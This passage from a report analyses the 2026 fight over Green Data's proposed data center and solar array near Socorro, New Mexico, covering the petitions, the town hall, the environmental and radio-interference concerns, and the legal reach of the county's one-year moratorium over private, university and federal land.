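Bowling reported that Thomas's petition, *No Data Center in Socorro, NM behind M Mountain!*, had more than 4,000 signatures by May 13. Paterson's *The Battle of Socorro (New Mexico) and the Futures of People* gives a total of 4,644 for June 1. New signatures nearly stopped after the university announced its withdrawal. The total on June 5 was 4,665, according to CounterPunch's *Battle of Socorro, New Mexico and the Uprising Against AI Data Centers* (2026). The petition's web page lists New Mexico's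 two US senators as the decision makers, although neither had a vote on the project.

Thomas also ran a Facebook page, Concerned Socorro, where she posted research on Green Data and AI-generated pictures of the project, including one that a company consultant had put on LinkedIn. She told Salas that she was not against technology but wanted it "done properly and with somebody who actually knows what they're doing". She told Broadband Breakfast she guessed that Bak had hoped to find "ignorant ranchers" who would trade their land for a short-term gain (*County Officials in New Mexico Agree to Vote on Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

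A second online petition asked the county for a moratorium. More than 1,000 residents had signed it by May 13, according to Bowling. A day later Broadband Breakfast reported more than 1,200 signatures on a "local petition", probably the same one.

Socorro County Concerned Citizens, a self-described nonpartisan group, made a similar demand. It wanted the commissioners to stop approving large data centers until the county had enforceable rules to protect water, energy systems, the environment, cultural resources and public health. This demand went further than the pause the county eventually adopted because the group set no end date.

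The signature counts are limited evidence of local opinion. People anywhere can sign a petition on Change.org, so the 4,644 signers were not all county residents. If they had been, they would have made up 28 percent of the county's 2020 population, children included. The moratorium petition is better evidence if its 1,200 signers were residents, as the press reported, but that is only about 7 percent of the population. Petitions also don't count the people who support a project.

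Nobody seems to have polled the county. In a national poll from February that GovTech cites, 52 percent of respondents said they would oppose a data center in their hometown and 28 percent would support one. Socorro's drought and the size of Green Data's plan probably pushed local opposition higher than that, but the county very likely has supporters beyond the few who spoke up.

### The city forum and Magdalena's resolution

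The Socorro city council held a forum on May 5 for discussion, with no vote on the agenda. Residents packed both the forum and the university's town hall two weeks later, Bowling reported.

On May 11, a majority of Magdalena's elected leaders passed their resolution against the data center and the solar array, writing that approving the project could harm surrounding communities. Magdalena would have been one of the closest, since Data Center Map puts the site north of the highway that connects the village to Socorro. The village had no power over land outside its limits, but Jackson acknowledged its concerns in his June 2 letter on New Mexico Tech's website.

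### The May 19 town hall

Slides from New Mexico Tech show that the university had planned for Jackson's team to speak first and take questions, followed by Green Data, with general questions at the end. Forrie J. Smith, a rancher from San Acacia who acts in the television series *Yellowstone*, was the first person at the microphone. He urged opponents to protest at the next regents' meeting too.

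Opponents kept control of the meeting from then on. They heckled Jackson and the Green Data executives and objected whenever someone tried to project the company's presentation. Three chairs set out on the stage for the executives stayed empty for nearly four hours, according to Bowling. Some people wore "S.O.S. Socorro" shirts, a play on the town's name, which means "help" in Spanish. When Jackson asked whether the university could make data centers better, the audience booed.

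When Bak spoke, he told a resident whose sign read "Big data big lie" that the sign was "not wrong", and he blamed the industry's reputation for his company's poor start. He called the residents' concerns "very valid" and said Green Data was trying to do something different, GovTech reported.

Opponents shouted down the presentation and so gave up a chance to question the company about its slides, even though many of their complaints were about missing information. They had some reason to expect little from the slides, since Bak had been giving talks since March without publishing a map or a cooling design. Paterson, who was there, described the opposition as nearly unanimous. That is a fair description of the people who spoke, but anyone who liked the project would have needed some courage to say so at the meeting.

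After Jackson's June 2 announcement, one group of residents said it was forming a nonprofit to oppose any future data center and work to protect water, according to CounterPunch.

### Vasquez's statement and Bak's promise

US Representative Gabe Vasquez, a Democrat whose district covers much of southern New Mexico, endorsed the moratorium in the last week of May. In a statement that Bowling quoted, he said the proposal offered "limited transparency and a lack of clear answers". He warned about the area's water, night sky and wildlife corridors.

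Rep. Gabe Vasquez's office later called the outcome "A Victory in Socorro" and said the company had pulled out in response to his leadership. The timing is consistent with that claim, since the university's announcement came a week after his statement. But Jackson gave the shortage of land as the main reason, and Bak was still arguing for the project on June 9. When Vasquez spoke, the petition already had thousands of signatures and the commissioners had taken their first vote.

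Bak had told the electric cooperative's trustees in March that his company did not go where people did not want it. "If the community says no," he said, "we're out."

Bak did not say who could speak for the community or what would count as a no. His promise committed him to little as long as he could decide when it applied. By late May, most of Magdalena's leaders and nearly everyone who spoke at the university's town hall had opposed the project. Only the commissioners represented the whole county, and so far they had just agreed to consider a pause. In his written reply to Vasquez, Bak said he looked forward to making his case "in the months ahead", so he evidently did not think the community had given its answer.

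### Radio interference with the Very Large Array

Several people at the May 19 town hall worried that the data center would interfere with the Very Large Array. The university's alumni association had raised the same concern. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO), which runs the telescope, does not seem to have taken a public position on Green Data's project. NRAO was dealing with a different source of interference that spring.

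On January 25, 2026, a wireless company switched on new equipment at a cell tower on Gray Hill, near the end of the array's east arm. It was the first base station near the array to transmit above 1 gigahertz, according to NRAO's *Spectrum Management Bi-Annual Report* (2026). Some of its signals fell within the S-band (2 to 4 gigahertz), one of the telescope's most heavily used ranges. They overloaded the receivers on the nearest antennas, making brightness measurements less reliable.

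NRAO suspended most regular S-band observing for weeks. Its engineers and the wireless company tested the tower one sector at a time. On April 24, the company turned off the frequencies causing interference in the two sectors facing the array. Normal observing resumed on May 6, the day after the city's forum on the data center. The two antennas closest to the tower may still pick up some interference, according to NRAO's *Saving the Quiet Sky*.

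Unlike a cell tower, a data center does not need to broadcast anything, but its electronics leak weak radio noise. US limits allow a commercial computer to leak roughly 0.3 millionths of a watt per megahertz at frequencies above 1 gigahertz. A million servers at that limit would leak 0.3 watts, while one sector of a cell tower commonly transmits 100 watts or more. The data center would also be much farther away, perhaps 35 miles from the center of the array.

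That makes trouble on the scale of Gray Hill unlikely, but it does not rule out interference. The telescope detects extremely faint signals, so even a fraction of a watt could spoil some observations if nothing blocked it. Hills and metal walls would block a lot, but the solar array would be harder to shield because its inverters, which convert the panels' output to alternating current, would be spread over thousands of acres. The inverters make most of their noise at low frequencies, including some that the telescope observes. An engineer would need a site and an equipment list to estimate the total interference.

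New cell towers or radio links for the project's workers might be a bigger risk than the servers. The array is in the New Mexico Radio Coordination Zone, where wireless companies coordinate with the observatory voluntarily, but around NRAO's former site at Green Bank, West Virginia, federal rules require coordination for new fixed transmitters that need a license. The wireless company at Gray Hill cooperated, but the interference took more than three months to fix.

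The telescope also matters to the local economy. Astronomers plan a successor, the next-generation Very Large Array, that would expand operations in Socorro and Magdalena. They expect it to double the current array's full-time radio astronomy workforce in the state, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *New Mexico’s Next Generation Radio-Astronomy*.

### Uranium dust and the explosives range

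Damacio Lopez, a former Socorro resident who works with Veterans for Peace, told the town hall that construction could stir up depleted uranium dust from old weapons tests. Paterson reports that New Mexico Tech carried out the tests. Depleted uranium is the dense, weakly radioactive metal left over from making enriched uranium, and some armies use it in armor-piercing ammunition. Inhaling its dust can damage the kidneys and lungs, so the concern is reasonable in principle.

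It is unknown whether this concern applied to Green Data's site, because no public soil survey shows how much uranium is in the ground there. The contamination could be confined to a few target areas. Grading thousands of acres would raise a lot of dust, so the university would have needed to sample the soil first. Its slides list safety and environmental issues as subjects to investigate but do not mention uranium.

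The petition's warning about electromagnetic interference at the university's explosives research center has some basis. Strong radio signals can set off some electric detonators, so blasting crews keep their distance from transmitters. But a data center's stray electromagnetic noise would be far weaker than those signals.

Space would have been the bigger problem. An explosives range needs empty land around it to keep people away from blasts and flying fragments, and the project would have brought construction crews and millions of glass panels. A reactor would have made the conflict worse, because federal regulators consider nearby explosion hazards when they review a site. But the university owns the center and would have been Green Data's landlord, so it had the power and a strong reason to keep the range and the project apart, which would have left even less land for the solar array.

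### Habitat, heat and the night sky

Cari Powell, a grower who was running for the county commission, told Bak at the town hall, "You cannot replant the desert." Desert soil and plants can take decades or longer to recover after machines scrape the ground. Ten thousand acres is only about a quarter of one percent of Socorro County, but a fenced block that size can cut off animals' routes or take over a rancher's grazing land. A conventional 10 GW solar farm would have needed about five times as much land.

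Bak said in his reply to Vasquez that the design minimized reliance on the region's land, water and grid. The claim about land is hard to accept, because Green Data wanted so much land in order to generate its own power. Generating its own power was the company's answer to worries about the grid, but it made the damage to habitat and views worse. Jackson's idea of a low-visibility array might have helped with the views, but it would not have saved the habitat, because a dense, low array covers more of the ground beneath it.

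The petition predicted that waste heat would raise local temperatures. At full power, 2 GW of computers would give off about 49 watts per square meter, averaged over the site, or roughly a fifth of the average sunlight there. But if the site's own solar panels supplied the electricity, most of that heat would have reached the ground as sunlight anyway. The extra warming would come mainly from the panels, which are darker than desert soil. Researchers in Arizona measured night air several degrees warmer inside a solar farm than over nearby desert. People next to the servers' cooling equipment might notice the heat, but a large effect seems unlikely in the city of Socorro, on the other side of the mountain.

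Vasquez said the project would "permanently alter" the night sky. Solar panels give off no light, so any glow would come from lamps around the buildings, roads and fences. Shielded lamps and motion sensors would prevent much of it. The university included light on its list of subjects to study, and New Mexico Tech had its own stake in the issue because it runs an optical observatory in the Magdalena Mountains.

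### Noise and historic land

Thomas told Salas that noise from a data center can carry as far as 15 miles in some cases, though that would be exceptional. If the site were as loud as normal conversation, about 60 decibels, at a distance of one mile, spreading alone would reduce the sound to about 36 decibels at 15 miles. That is quieter than most libraries, and the air would absorb much of the rest. A low hum might carry that far on a still night. Ranchers within a mile or two would have had more to worry about, particularly if Green Data had used dry coolers, which save water but need many fans.

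Other speakers objected that the project would intrude on sacred Indigenous land and historic Chicano land. Victor Savedra asked officials to respect the people living on "this land grant", CounterPunch reported. Spanish and Mexican governments granted land in New Mexico to settlers and communities before the United States took over the region in 1848. Press reports do not identify the sacred places or say which part of the grant the project would have crossed, and nobody could check without a map from Green Data. Any part of the project on federal land would have required a federal review of historic sites, including consultation with tribes.

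Powell made a broader complaint at the town hall with a poster showing a mushroom cloud and the words "Don't Sacrifice Us Again". The federal government tested the first atomic bomb nearby without warning the people who lived downwind. That history helps explain why people in Socorro put so little trust in assurances from outsiders.

### The power grid and local jobs

Residents at the town hall also feared that the data center would disrupt the electric grid. Green Data said its own solar array and batteries would power the site. If the site had stayed entirely off the grid, it would not have disrupted the local supply.

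The array would have fallen about half a gigawatt short in winter. At the average US rate of electricity use, Socorro County's residents account for about 23 megawatts, so drawing the shortfall from the grid would have added a load more than 20 times the county's own. The cooperative's lines could not have carried that without major new construction. A binding promise never to draw on the grid would have answered the objection.

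The petition's claim that the project "will NOT bring in jobs" was too strong. Scaling Oracle's forecast for Project Jupiter down to 2 GW gives about 1,200 permanent jobs, and even a quarter of that would matter in a county this small. Green Data seems to have published no comparable forecast for the data center, only Bak's estimate for a solar panel factory.

The petition's other point, that outsiders would take the jobs, was more plausible because some of the work needs specialized training. Officials can partly address this in advance. Bernalillo County, for example, requires data center developers who want tax incentives to give priority to local workers, according to GovTech.

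### The case for staying open to the project

Columnist Sherry Robinson thought the public debate had turned into "hysteria". Her column appeared in the Rio Grande Sun on June 4, two days after the university withdrew, but she wrote as if the talks were still going on (Robinson). She argued that companies will build data centers somewhere and that New Mexico would be committing "economic suicide" by refusing them. She asked readers whether they wanted their children and grandchildren to find jobs in the state or keep leaving it.

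Robinson also thought public pressure could improve these projects. She pointed out that Project Jupiter's developers had given up natural gas turbines for expensive fuel cells, and that a company in Gallup had offered to run its data center on wastewater. Project Jupiter's developers had communicated badly at first but later answered every question from Heath Haussamen, an independent journalist who had covered the project from the start.

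Her examples support bargaining with developers, but a county without zoning has little to bargain with. A pause to write rules would have strengthened its position. "Economic suicide" is an exaggeration, and she offered no figures to support it. She was more convincing about the town hall, which gave the university's experts no chance to examine the plan in public.

At the June 9 county meeting, a few residents worried that the moratorium and the rules to follow would discourage other businesses. Bowling quoted Michael Hanover as saying, "We have, in Socorro, a declining population issue." Hanover wanted the county to be open to "responsible business". The county's population did fall by more than 7 percent in the decade after the 2010 census, which counted 17,866 people. It is doubtful that one moratorium on data centers would discourage, say, a food processor or a clinic, but a reputation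 for turning companies away could hurt a small county.

Gonzales, the commission's chair, had some sympathy with that view. He told the Santa Fe New Mexican in late May that it was hard for a rural community to stay small and still make a living. A data center might be the best thing for the county, he said, but "the shoe's got to fit." He did not think money was all that mattered, and he wanted to use the year to gather information. He told Bowling that the county's concerns about any data center, from Green Data or another developer, were water, electricity and the environment.

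## The two votes and what the county can stop

The moratorium that Socorro County's commissioners adopted in June 2026 might not have stopped Green Data, because the company planned to lease land from a state university that believed it was exempt from county land rules.

### The May 12 vote

Public comment normally comes at the start of commission meetings, according to Socorro County's *Board of County Commissioners* web page. On May 12, the commissioners changed the agenda as the meeting began so they could vote on the moratorium first, and they voted without discussion. Several residents had spent the day thinking about how to persuade them, and many used their turn at the podium to say thank you instead, Bowling reported.

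The vote only started the process. The commissioners still had to hold public meetings, gather comments and vote on the moratorium itself, so residents could still speak before that second vote. But because the commissioners skipped the discussion, residents left without hearing what the moratorium was meant to achieve.

Allan Sauter, who lives in Lemitar, north of the city of Socorro, hoped the project would not come back "like a vampire" to haunt the county when the pause ended. Jon Hertz, another resident, thought the vote proved Bak should leave, since Bak had promised to go if the community said no. Harold Pope, a state senator from Albuquerque who was running for lieutenant governor, told the commissioners that their decisions affected the whole state and that he feared data centers were "the new extractive industry".

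Press reports do not mention a separate county hearing before June 9. The university hosted the large town hall on May 19. The commission usually meets on the second and fourth Tuesdays of the month, which would have put a regular meeting on May 26. By late May the county had settled on a one-year moratorium, and Gonzales, the commission's chair, expected a vote on June 9. He told the Santa Fe New Mexican that the date could change because he wanted to be present for the vote, according to GovTech.

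### The June 9 vote

The commissioners kept to that date. They prohibited data centers and related infrastructure projects on unincorporated land for a year, and they began forming an advisory committee of experts and residents to study the subject and recommend rules, Bowling reported. Any permanent rules would need another vote by the commissioners.

Hertz spoke again and thanked the commissioners for listening. He said he supported renewable energy, but not projects that "gobble up our local resources" to benefit billionaires and large cities outside New Mexico.

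Bak spoke after the last resident. He said he welcomed the advisory committee and the study of possible rules. He acknowledged that some residents doubted his claims, which he attributed partly to opposition to other data centers around the country. "But we're not other projects all across the country," he said.

In his reported remarks, he did not ask the commissioners to vote no. He had little to gain from a fight that evening, since the university had let its agreement with him lapse a week earlier and he had no site to build on.

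### What the moratorium covers

Published accounts are consistent on the moratorium's length, the land it covers and the kinds of projects it prohibits. They do not include its definitions, exemptions, penalties or exact end date, or specify whether the commissioners passed an ordinance or a resolution.

Whether the measure is an ordinance or a resolution makes the biggest difference. A county ordinance is a local law that binds everyone in the area it covers. A resolution usually states a policy or directs the county's own staff. A resolution could stop county employees from approving a data center, but that would have little effect in a county where a landowner needs almost no county approval to build one.

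The timing of the two votes suggests that the moratorium is an ordinance. New Mexico counties generally have to publish a proposed ordinance's title and subject in a newspaper at least two weeks before the final vote, and commissions often hold a preliminary vote to start that process. The May 12 vote fits this pattern, and the four weeks before June 9 left enough time for the notice. GovTech's report also calls the measure "legislation". But a commission can vote twice on a resolution too, and Sierra County (2026) used a resolution for its own moratorium in July.

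The end date also depends on whether the moratorium is a resolution or an ordinance. A resolution would normally take effect at once, so the year would end on June 9, 2027. An ordinance normally takes effect 30 days after the county clerk records it, so the year would end in about the second week of July 2027, unless the commissioners find an urgent need for it to take effect sooner.

If the moratorium is an ordinance, its penalties are probably small, because state law caps the punishment for breaking most county ordinances at a $300 fine and 90 days in jail. That fine would do little to deter a developer spending billions of dollars, so the county would need a court order to stop the work. Lenders would be reluctant to finance a project that a judge might halt.

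The definition of a data center also matters, because almost every large institution has a room full of servers. Santa Fe County commissioners first proposed an ordinance covering data centers of 100 megawatts or more. After public comment, they lowered the threshold to one megawatt, roughly the electricity use of 1,000 homes. Either threshold would have covered Green Data's 2-gigawatt plan. A low threshold, or none, could also affect projects that few people in Socorro object to, such as a computing building for the planned successor to the Very Large Array, if a private company built it on unincorporated land.

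"Related infrastructure" is the vaguest term in the reports. A caption with Bowling's May article refers to "related energy infrastructure", so the commissioners probably had in mind Green Data's solar array, which would have taken up most of the site. But if the moratorium covers a solar farm only when it serves a data center, a developer could build the solar farm first, sell the power to the grid and propose the data center after the year is up. Hill County, Texas, avoided part of this problem by naming energy storage in its moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).

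State law could also limit the county's control over a very large solar farm. New Mexico's Public Regulation Commission, which oversees utilities, must approve the location of any power plant of 300 megawatts or more that generates electricity for sale to the public. Green Data's proposed array was more than 30 times that size. The commission can override a local land rule that it finds unreasonably restrictive and contrary to the public interest. It is debatable whether selling power only to tenants on the same site counts as selling to the public, but an array built first for the grid would clearly qualify.

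### Why a county without zoning needed a pause

Most county moratoriums on data centers pause a permit. Phillips County, Colorado, for example, already requires a "Major Land Use Change" permit for a data center. Its resolution, *Authorizing the Adoption of a Temporary Moratorium on Processing Applications* (2026), stops staff from processing applications while officials improve rules they consider inadequate. Santa Fe County also stopped issuing development permits, according to KANW's *Santa Fe County becomes latest New Mexico community to adopt data center* (2026).

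Even without a moratorium, a developer in those counties would have had to apply, neighbors would have received notice, and officials could have set conditions or rejected the application.

A rancher in Socorro County did not need the county's permission to use private land for a data center. The county's *public works* page lists a 1997 subdivision ordinance, so a developer might have needed approval to split a ranch into smaller parcels. But the ordinance would not have let the county stop a developer who bought or leased the whole ranch. State agencies would still have reviewed water rights and construction safety, but they do not decide whether a data center belongs in a particular valley.

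So Socorro County's moratorium had to prohibit the activity itself. It also had to come before the permanent rules, because new land-use rules usually exempt existing lawful uses. If the commissioners had announced they were writing a zoning code without imposing a pause, a developer could have rushed to start building before the code took effect. New Mexico courts generally protect a developer who has received official approval and made substantial commitments because of it. In a county that requires no approval, a developer might argue that construction alone should be enough to earn that protection.

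Green Data could not win that race because it had no land. The stronger reason for a pause was that the county might not know which other developers were coming. It had learned about Green Data's project from a talk to the electric cooperative. In Hill County, the head of the county government knew of at least eight planned data centers, mainly because he had heard that farmers were selling land. The Texas Tribune reported that developers there did not have to tell the county anything.

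Gonzales linked the pause to a broader change in his thinking. Farmers and ranchers had kept zoning out of the county for years, but he told Bowling that staying "rural and small" was getting harder because a county now needed some protections. Some people who wanted the data center stopped may also dislike a zoning code that tells them where they can put a barn or workshop.

The advisory committee could avoid much of that conflict by recommending rules for only a few large industries. Otero County, in southern New Mexico, drafted similar rules for solar and wind farms. 2nd Life Media Alamogordo's *Otero County Advances Draft Ordinance to Regulate Utility-Scale Renewables* (2026) describes rules for where and how companies can build and how they take down the equipment afterward. Otero County based the draft on its police power, a government's general authority to protect public health and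 safety. Socorro County could require a data center developer to submit a water budget, a noise study and a cleanup bond without zoning the whole county.

### Where the county gets its power

New Mexico counties can make laws only because the legislature lets them. They have two main sources of authority for land rules, and Valencia County's *Ordinance 2022 03 Establishing Natural Resource Overlay Zone* (2022) cites both.

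New Mexico's statute on county ordinances gives counties the same powers as cities except where other laws limit them. It allows ordinances that protect safety and health, promote prosperity, and improve the "order, comfort and convenience" of the county and its inhabitants. The state zoning law lets a county regulate the location and use of buildings and land outside its cities and villages. Socorro County already had this zoning power but had chosen not to use it.

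An ordinance under the general statute requires two weeks' notice in a newspaper. A zoning rule requires a public hearing, with at least 15 days' notice in a newspaper, and must conform to a comprehensive plan, which sets out how the county should develop.

A moratorium on one kind of land use looks a lot like zoning, even if the county calls it something else, so a challenger could argue that the commissioners should have followed the zoning procedure. The county could reply that it was temporarily using its general power to protect health and safety, and had not sorted land into districts. Its case would be much easier if it met the stricter notice rule anyway, which it had time to do after May 12. The plan requirement might be harder to meet in a county that has never had zoning.

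A developer might also argue that the county was trying to take over the job of the State Engineer, who decides who may use water and for what. That argument would be stronger against a permanent ban based only on water use. The commissioners were also concerned about electricity and the environment, and a county can consider how a new industry would affect local water supplies without deciding who owns a water right.

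### How courts treat temporary halts

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property. A rule that severely limits what owners can do with their land can also count as a taking, even if they keep the title. The main Supreme Court decision on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive lots around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked on a regional plan. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they could not build anything during that time. The court disagreed, 6 to 3. The majority reasoned that a court must consider the property as a whole, including its future. Land that an owner cannot build on for a while keeps most of its value, because the owner can build later. The justices also worried that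 if every pause required payment, officials would rush their planning or skip it.

Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented. He thought that from the owners' point of view, the ban was no different from the government taking a lease on their land, which it would have had to pay for.

A moratorium can still be vulnerable under the decision because courts weigh the circumstances of each case, using factors from an earlier dispute over New York's Grand Central Terminal. They look at how much money the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action is involved. The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* also wrote that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism", although it accepted that 32 months could be reasonable.

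Socorro County's one-year pause stays within that mark. Santa Fe County's 18-month pause exceeds it, though that county had more notice and hearing procedures to rely on and no data center proposals pending when it voted. Socorro County Concerned Citizens wanted an indefinite pause, lasting "unless and until" enforceable rules existed. That would have been harder to defend, because a landowner could have argued that the county could keep it forever by never finishing the rules.

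The pause is also much narrower than the one at Lake Tahoe. A rancher in Socorro County can still graze cattle, build a house, sell the land or lease it for most other purposes. Suppose the rancher had a tenant ready to pay rent for a data center for decades, and the moratorium delayed the first payment by a year. At a 6 percent discount rate, the delay would reduce the rent's present value by about 6 percent. Courts usually require a far greater loss before they call a regulation a taking.

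Green Data would have had an even weaker claim. It owned no land in the county, had filed no application and held only a preliminary agreement, which ended before the vote. Bak had known since at least May 12 that a moratorium was likely.

The county would still have to show that it had a legitimate reason to act and was using the time for its stated purpose. The drought and the possible size of the project are good reasons. The advisory committee would help show that the county is using the time as it said it would, if the committee meets and produces something. If the year ended with no draft rules and the commissioners extended the pause, a judge would have more reason to suspect that the county had wanted a ban from the start.

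### Hill County's retreat

Hill County, Texas, approved its moratorium on the same day as Socorro County's first vote and gave it up about three weeks later. The two counties had similar worries, but Hill County's legal position was much weaker.

Hill County's commissioners split 2-2 on May 12, and County Judge Shane Brassell, who leads the county's governing board, broke the tie in favor of the moratorium. The county attorney, David Holmes, had warned them that a moratorium exceeded their authority and would probably lead to a lawsuit, according to The Lakelander's *hill county passes first data center moratorium* (2026). Commissioner Scotty Hawkins, who voted no, said he also wanted to stop data centers but did not think the moratorium was legal.

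On May 27, the developer RCM Hill sued in federal court in Austin for $100 million. Goldenstein, a Texas Tribune reporter, wrote that the company had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for a data center. RCM Hill said the county had "exceeded its lawful powers" and that the delay might keep it from meeting the state's requirements for connecting to the power grid. On June 4, the commissioners voted unanimously to replace the moratorium with a checklist for data center developers.

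That was five days before Socorro County's final vote, and its commissioners went ahead anyway. They had good reasons to expect a better result, because New Mexico's legislature has given counties general ordinance powers and zoning authority. Texas cities can zone, but Texas counties generally have no power to block development, and a state senator there had already asked the attorney general to investigate counties that adopted moratoriums.

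Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the legality of Hill County's pause was unsettled because the state had no good test case. He thought the county was on "good grounds" because the pause had an end date and responded to possible risks to health and safety. The county did not wait for a judge to decide. The cost of defending against a $100 million claim can be enough to make a rural government back down, even when its lawyers have a reasonable argument.

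Officials in Raton, a small city in northern New Mexico, postponed a decision on a moratorium the same evening Socorro County voted, and one city commissioner worried about liability, States Newsroom reported. Raton had signed a memorandum of understanding with a data center company, while Socorro County had no agreement of its own with Green Data. Socorro County was safer in June 2026 mainly because nobody with a signed land contract and a deadline seems to have been ready to sue, but it could face the same pressure from another developer.

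Brassell considered the short moratorium a success. He said it gave the county time to write the checklist and learn about projects it had not known about, and that some of the less honest developers left. Goldenstein does not name the projects that left. Still, Brassell's account suggests that even a pause with doubtful legal force can change what developers do, especially those who have not yet spent much.

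### Private and city land

The county's authority is strongest over private land outside the city of Socorro and the village of Magdalena. If the commissioners passed an ordinance, a rancher there could not build a data center or lease land for one until the year was over.

The moratorium does not apply inside the city or the village, because each has its own elected government and county ordinances in New Mexico stop at municipal boundaries. The university's main campus is in the city, so the moratorium would not have covered a data center there, regardless of who built it.

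Those boundaries can also move, because New Mexico lets a city annex neighboring land if the owners of most of it ask and the city council agrees. A developer with land next to the city could therefore try to leave the county's jurisdiction during the moratorium. Residents packed the city's May 5 forum to oppose the project, so the council would have struggled to approve annexation for Green Data. Annexation could be more tempting for a smaller project that offered the city new tax revenue.

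### Federal land

The federal government owns much of Socorro County, and residents said the area Green Data was considering included some federal land. A private company needs permission to build there from the agency that manages the land, which for ordinary public rangeland is usually the Bureau of Land Management.

A county cannot veto a federal agency's own use of federal land, but its power over a private company on that land is less certain. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Company* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a mining company working in a national forest. The Court distinguished environmental regulation, which limits the damage from an activity, from land use planning, which decides whether the activity can take place. It assumed, without deciding, that federal law barred the state from land use planning on that land.

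Socorro County's moratorium is much closer to the second, because it prohibits data centers whatever their design. It might therefore fail on federal land, though a later rule on noise or dust could survive there. Federal law does require the bureau to coordinate its planning with local governments and to make its plans consistent with theirs as far as it can. Without a county land use plan, the bureau has little to match, which is another reason for the advisory committee to write something down.

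Thousands of acres of solar panels would also have needed an environmental review for federal approval, and that review could easily have taken longer than a one-year pause.

### State trust land and university land

In *City of Santa Fe v. Armijo* (1981), the New Mexico Supreme Court held that the city could not enforce its historic zoning rules against the state land commissioner. Local governments get their zoning power from the legislature, and the legislature had not clearly given them power over the state itself.

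The case supports the university's position, at least for its own buildings. Katie Ismael, New Mexico Tech's spokesperson, told the Santa Fe New Mexican that the university believed it was exempt from local zoning and building ordinances on campus property because it is state-owned. The county probably could not stop the university from building a laboratory on its own land outside the city. Sierra County acknowledged a similar limit in its July resolution, saying it had "no regulatory authority" over development at the state-owned Spaceport America.

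Gonzales seemed to accept that the university might be right. He said that the measure might not affect the proposed project, according to GovTech.

But under Green Data's proposal, the university would have leased the land to a private company, which would have built the data center and rented space to other private companies. The closest precedent is *County of Santa Fe v. Milagro Wireless* (2001), a New Mexico Court of Appeals decision about a company that leased state land for a wireless tower. It supports the view that a private business does not gain the state's immunity just by renting from the state.

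That view makes sense because the immunity exists to keep local governments from interfering with the state's work, and running a commercial data center is not normally the state's work. The university could have replied that it needed the rent to pay for teaching and research, but by that reasoning any business renting state land, including a shopping mall or a landfill, could ignore local rules.

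The university would have had a better argument if it had taken a real part in the project, such as by owning the building, using some of the computers for research or training students there. Jackson often described the idea as a public-private partnership, and a court might have seen a shared research facility differently from a plain land lease. Much would have depended on the details, which the two sides had not negotiated. The lease could also have settled the question by requiring Green Data to follow local law.

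State trust land raises the same issue. The State Land Office manages it to earn money for schools, universities and other public institutions. Under *Armijo*, a county cannot apply its zoning to the Land Office. A private tenant has a weaker claim to immunity, even though its rent serves the land's purpose. The land commissioner can refuse a lease, so the commissioner's decision may matter more in practice than the county's.

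Ismael wrote that the university would fully consider "the language and intent of any local ordinances or moratoriums" as part of its fact-finding. That statement did not commit the university to comply, but it employs so many of the county's residents that building something the county had just prohibited would have hurt it politically.

### Powers that do not depend on who owns the land

A county can refuse to help a project that it cannot prohibit. Developers of large data centers often ask local governments for a tax break through industrial revenue bonds, as Project Jupiter's developers did in Doña Ana County. Socorro County could have declined to issue such bonds for Green Data, including on university land, without needing a moratorium or zoning.

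Bernalillo County relies mainly on conditions its commissioners set for data centers that want tax incentives. Developers must offset their water use, pay salaries above the area's median, and give priority to local workers. They must also use power from the regulated public grid or from a microgrid (a small local power system) that is fully renewable.

Commissioner Eric Olivas, who sponsored the measure, expected it to cover the vast majority of projects because most developers want the incentives. About three-quarters of the public comments opposed it, and most of those came from people who wanted a complete ban. This approach doesn't work on a developer willing to pay full taxes. Socorro County would have had less to offer than Bernalillo County, which has a bigger workforce and a large city, but the tax break itself could have been worth a great deal to a project costing tens of billions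 of dollars.

The county would also have had some influence through its roads. Trucks would have had to deliver millions of solar panels, and they would have damaged any county roads they used. The county could have insisted that Green Data agree to pay for repairs, which would have raised the company's costs slightly but would not have stopped the project.

### Which version of the project the county could have blocked

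What the county could stop depends on where Green Data would have put each part of the project, but the company never published a site map. New Mexico Tech held less than half of the land the project needed, so more than 5,000 acres would have had to come from someone else.

The computers needed much less room. If they used as much land per gigawatt as in Zenith's plan for Chaves County, the buildings for a 2-gigawatt data center would take up fewer than 500 acres. Green Data could have put all the buildings on university land and used neighboring ranches for part of the solar array. The moratorium would then have been more likely to stop the panels on the ranches than the data center they were meant to power.

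The table assumes that the commissioners passed a valid ordinance.

| Version of the project | Could the moratorium have blocked it? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Data center and array on private ranches | Yes | Whether a court would require zoning procedures |
| Data center on leased university land, part of the array on ranches | Probably the ranch part, and perhaps the data center | Whether a private tenant shares the university's immunity, and whether "related infrastructure" includes the array |
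| Data center that the university owned and ran on its own land | Almost certainly not | Whether the university's role was genuine |
| Private project on federal land | Doubtful | Whether federal law overrides a county prohibition |
| Project on land annexed by the city of Socorro | No | Whether the city council would agree to annex the land |

The version Bak promoted was closest to the second row. The county had a reasonable case for blocking both parts, because Green Data would have been a commercial tenant. Green Data and the university could have sued, though, and the lawsuit might have outlasted the moratorium.

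The one-year limit weakened the moratorium even more. Ismael expected any construction to begin after the moratorium expired, and the reported terms did not prevent Green Data from spending the year on designs, land deals and financing. The pause would have directly affected only the 2026 construction start in the directory listing, which the company had no realistic chance of meeting.

Permanent rules would cover private ranches with no end date and could apply to the solar array as well, though the county would have the same trouble applying them to university and federal land. If the commissioners adopt no permanent rules and let the moratorium expire, a developer with private land will again be able to build a data center in Socorro County without the county's permission.

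## The Spaceport plan, other counties and the state legislature

With its June 9 vote, Socorro County also began forming an advisory committee to recommend rules, Bowling reported. By early December, the county did not seem to have published the members' names, and no recommendations had appeared.

The committee does not have long. Searchlight New Mexico's *Grant County residents raise alarm over secretive proposed data center* calls the county's measure an ordinance. If that is right, the moratorium probably lasts until the second week of July 2027, not June 9. New rules would take effect after 30 days. To avoid a gap, the commissioners would have to vote by June 8 on their usual meeting schedule, or by April 27 if the moratorium ends in June. They must also publish a notice two weeks before the vote, so they need a finished draft by late May at the latest, and possibly by early April.

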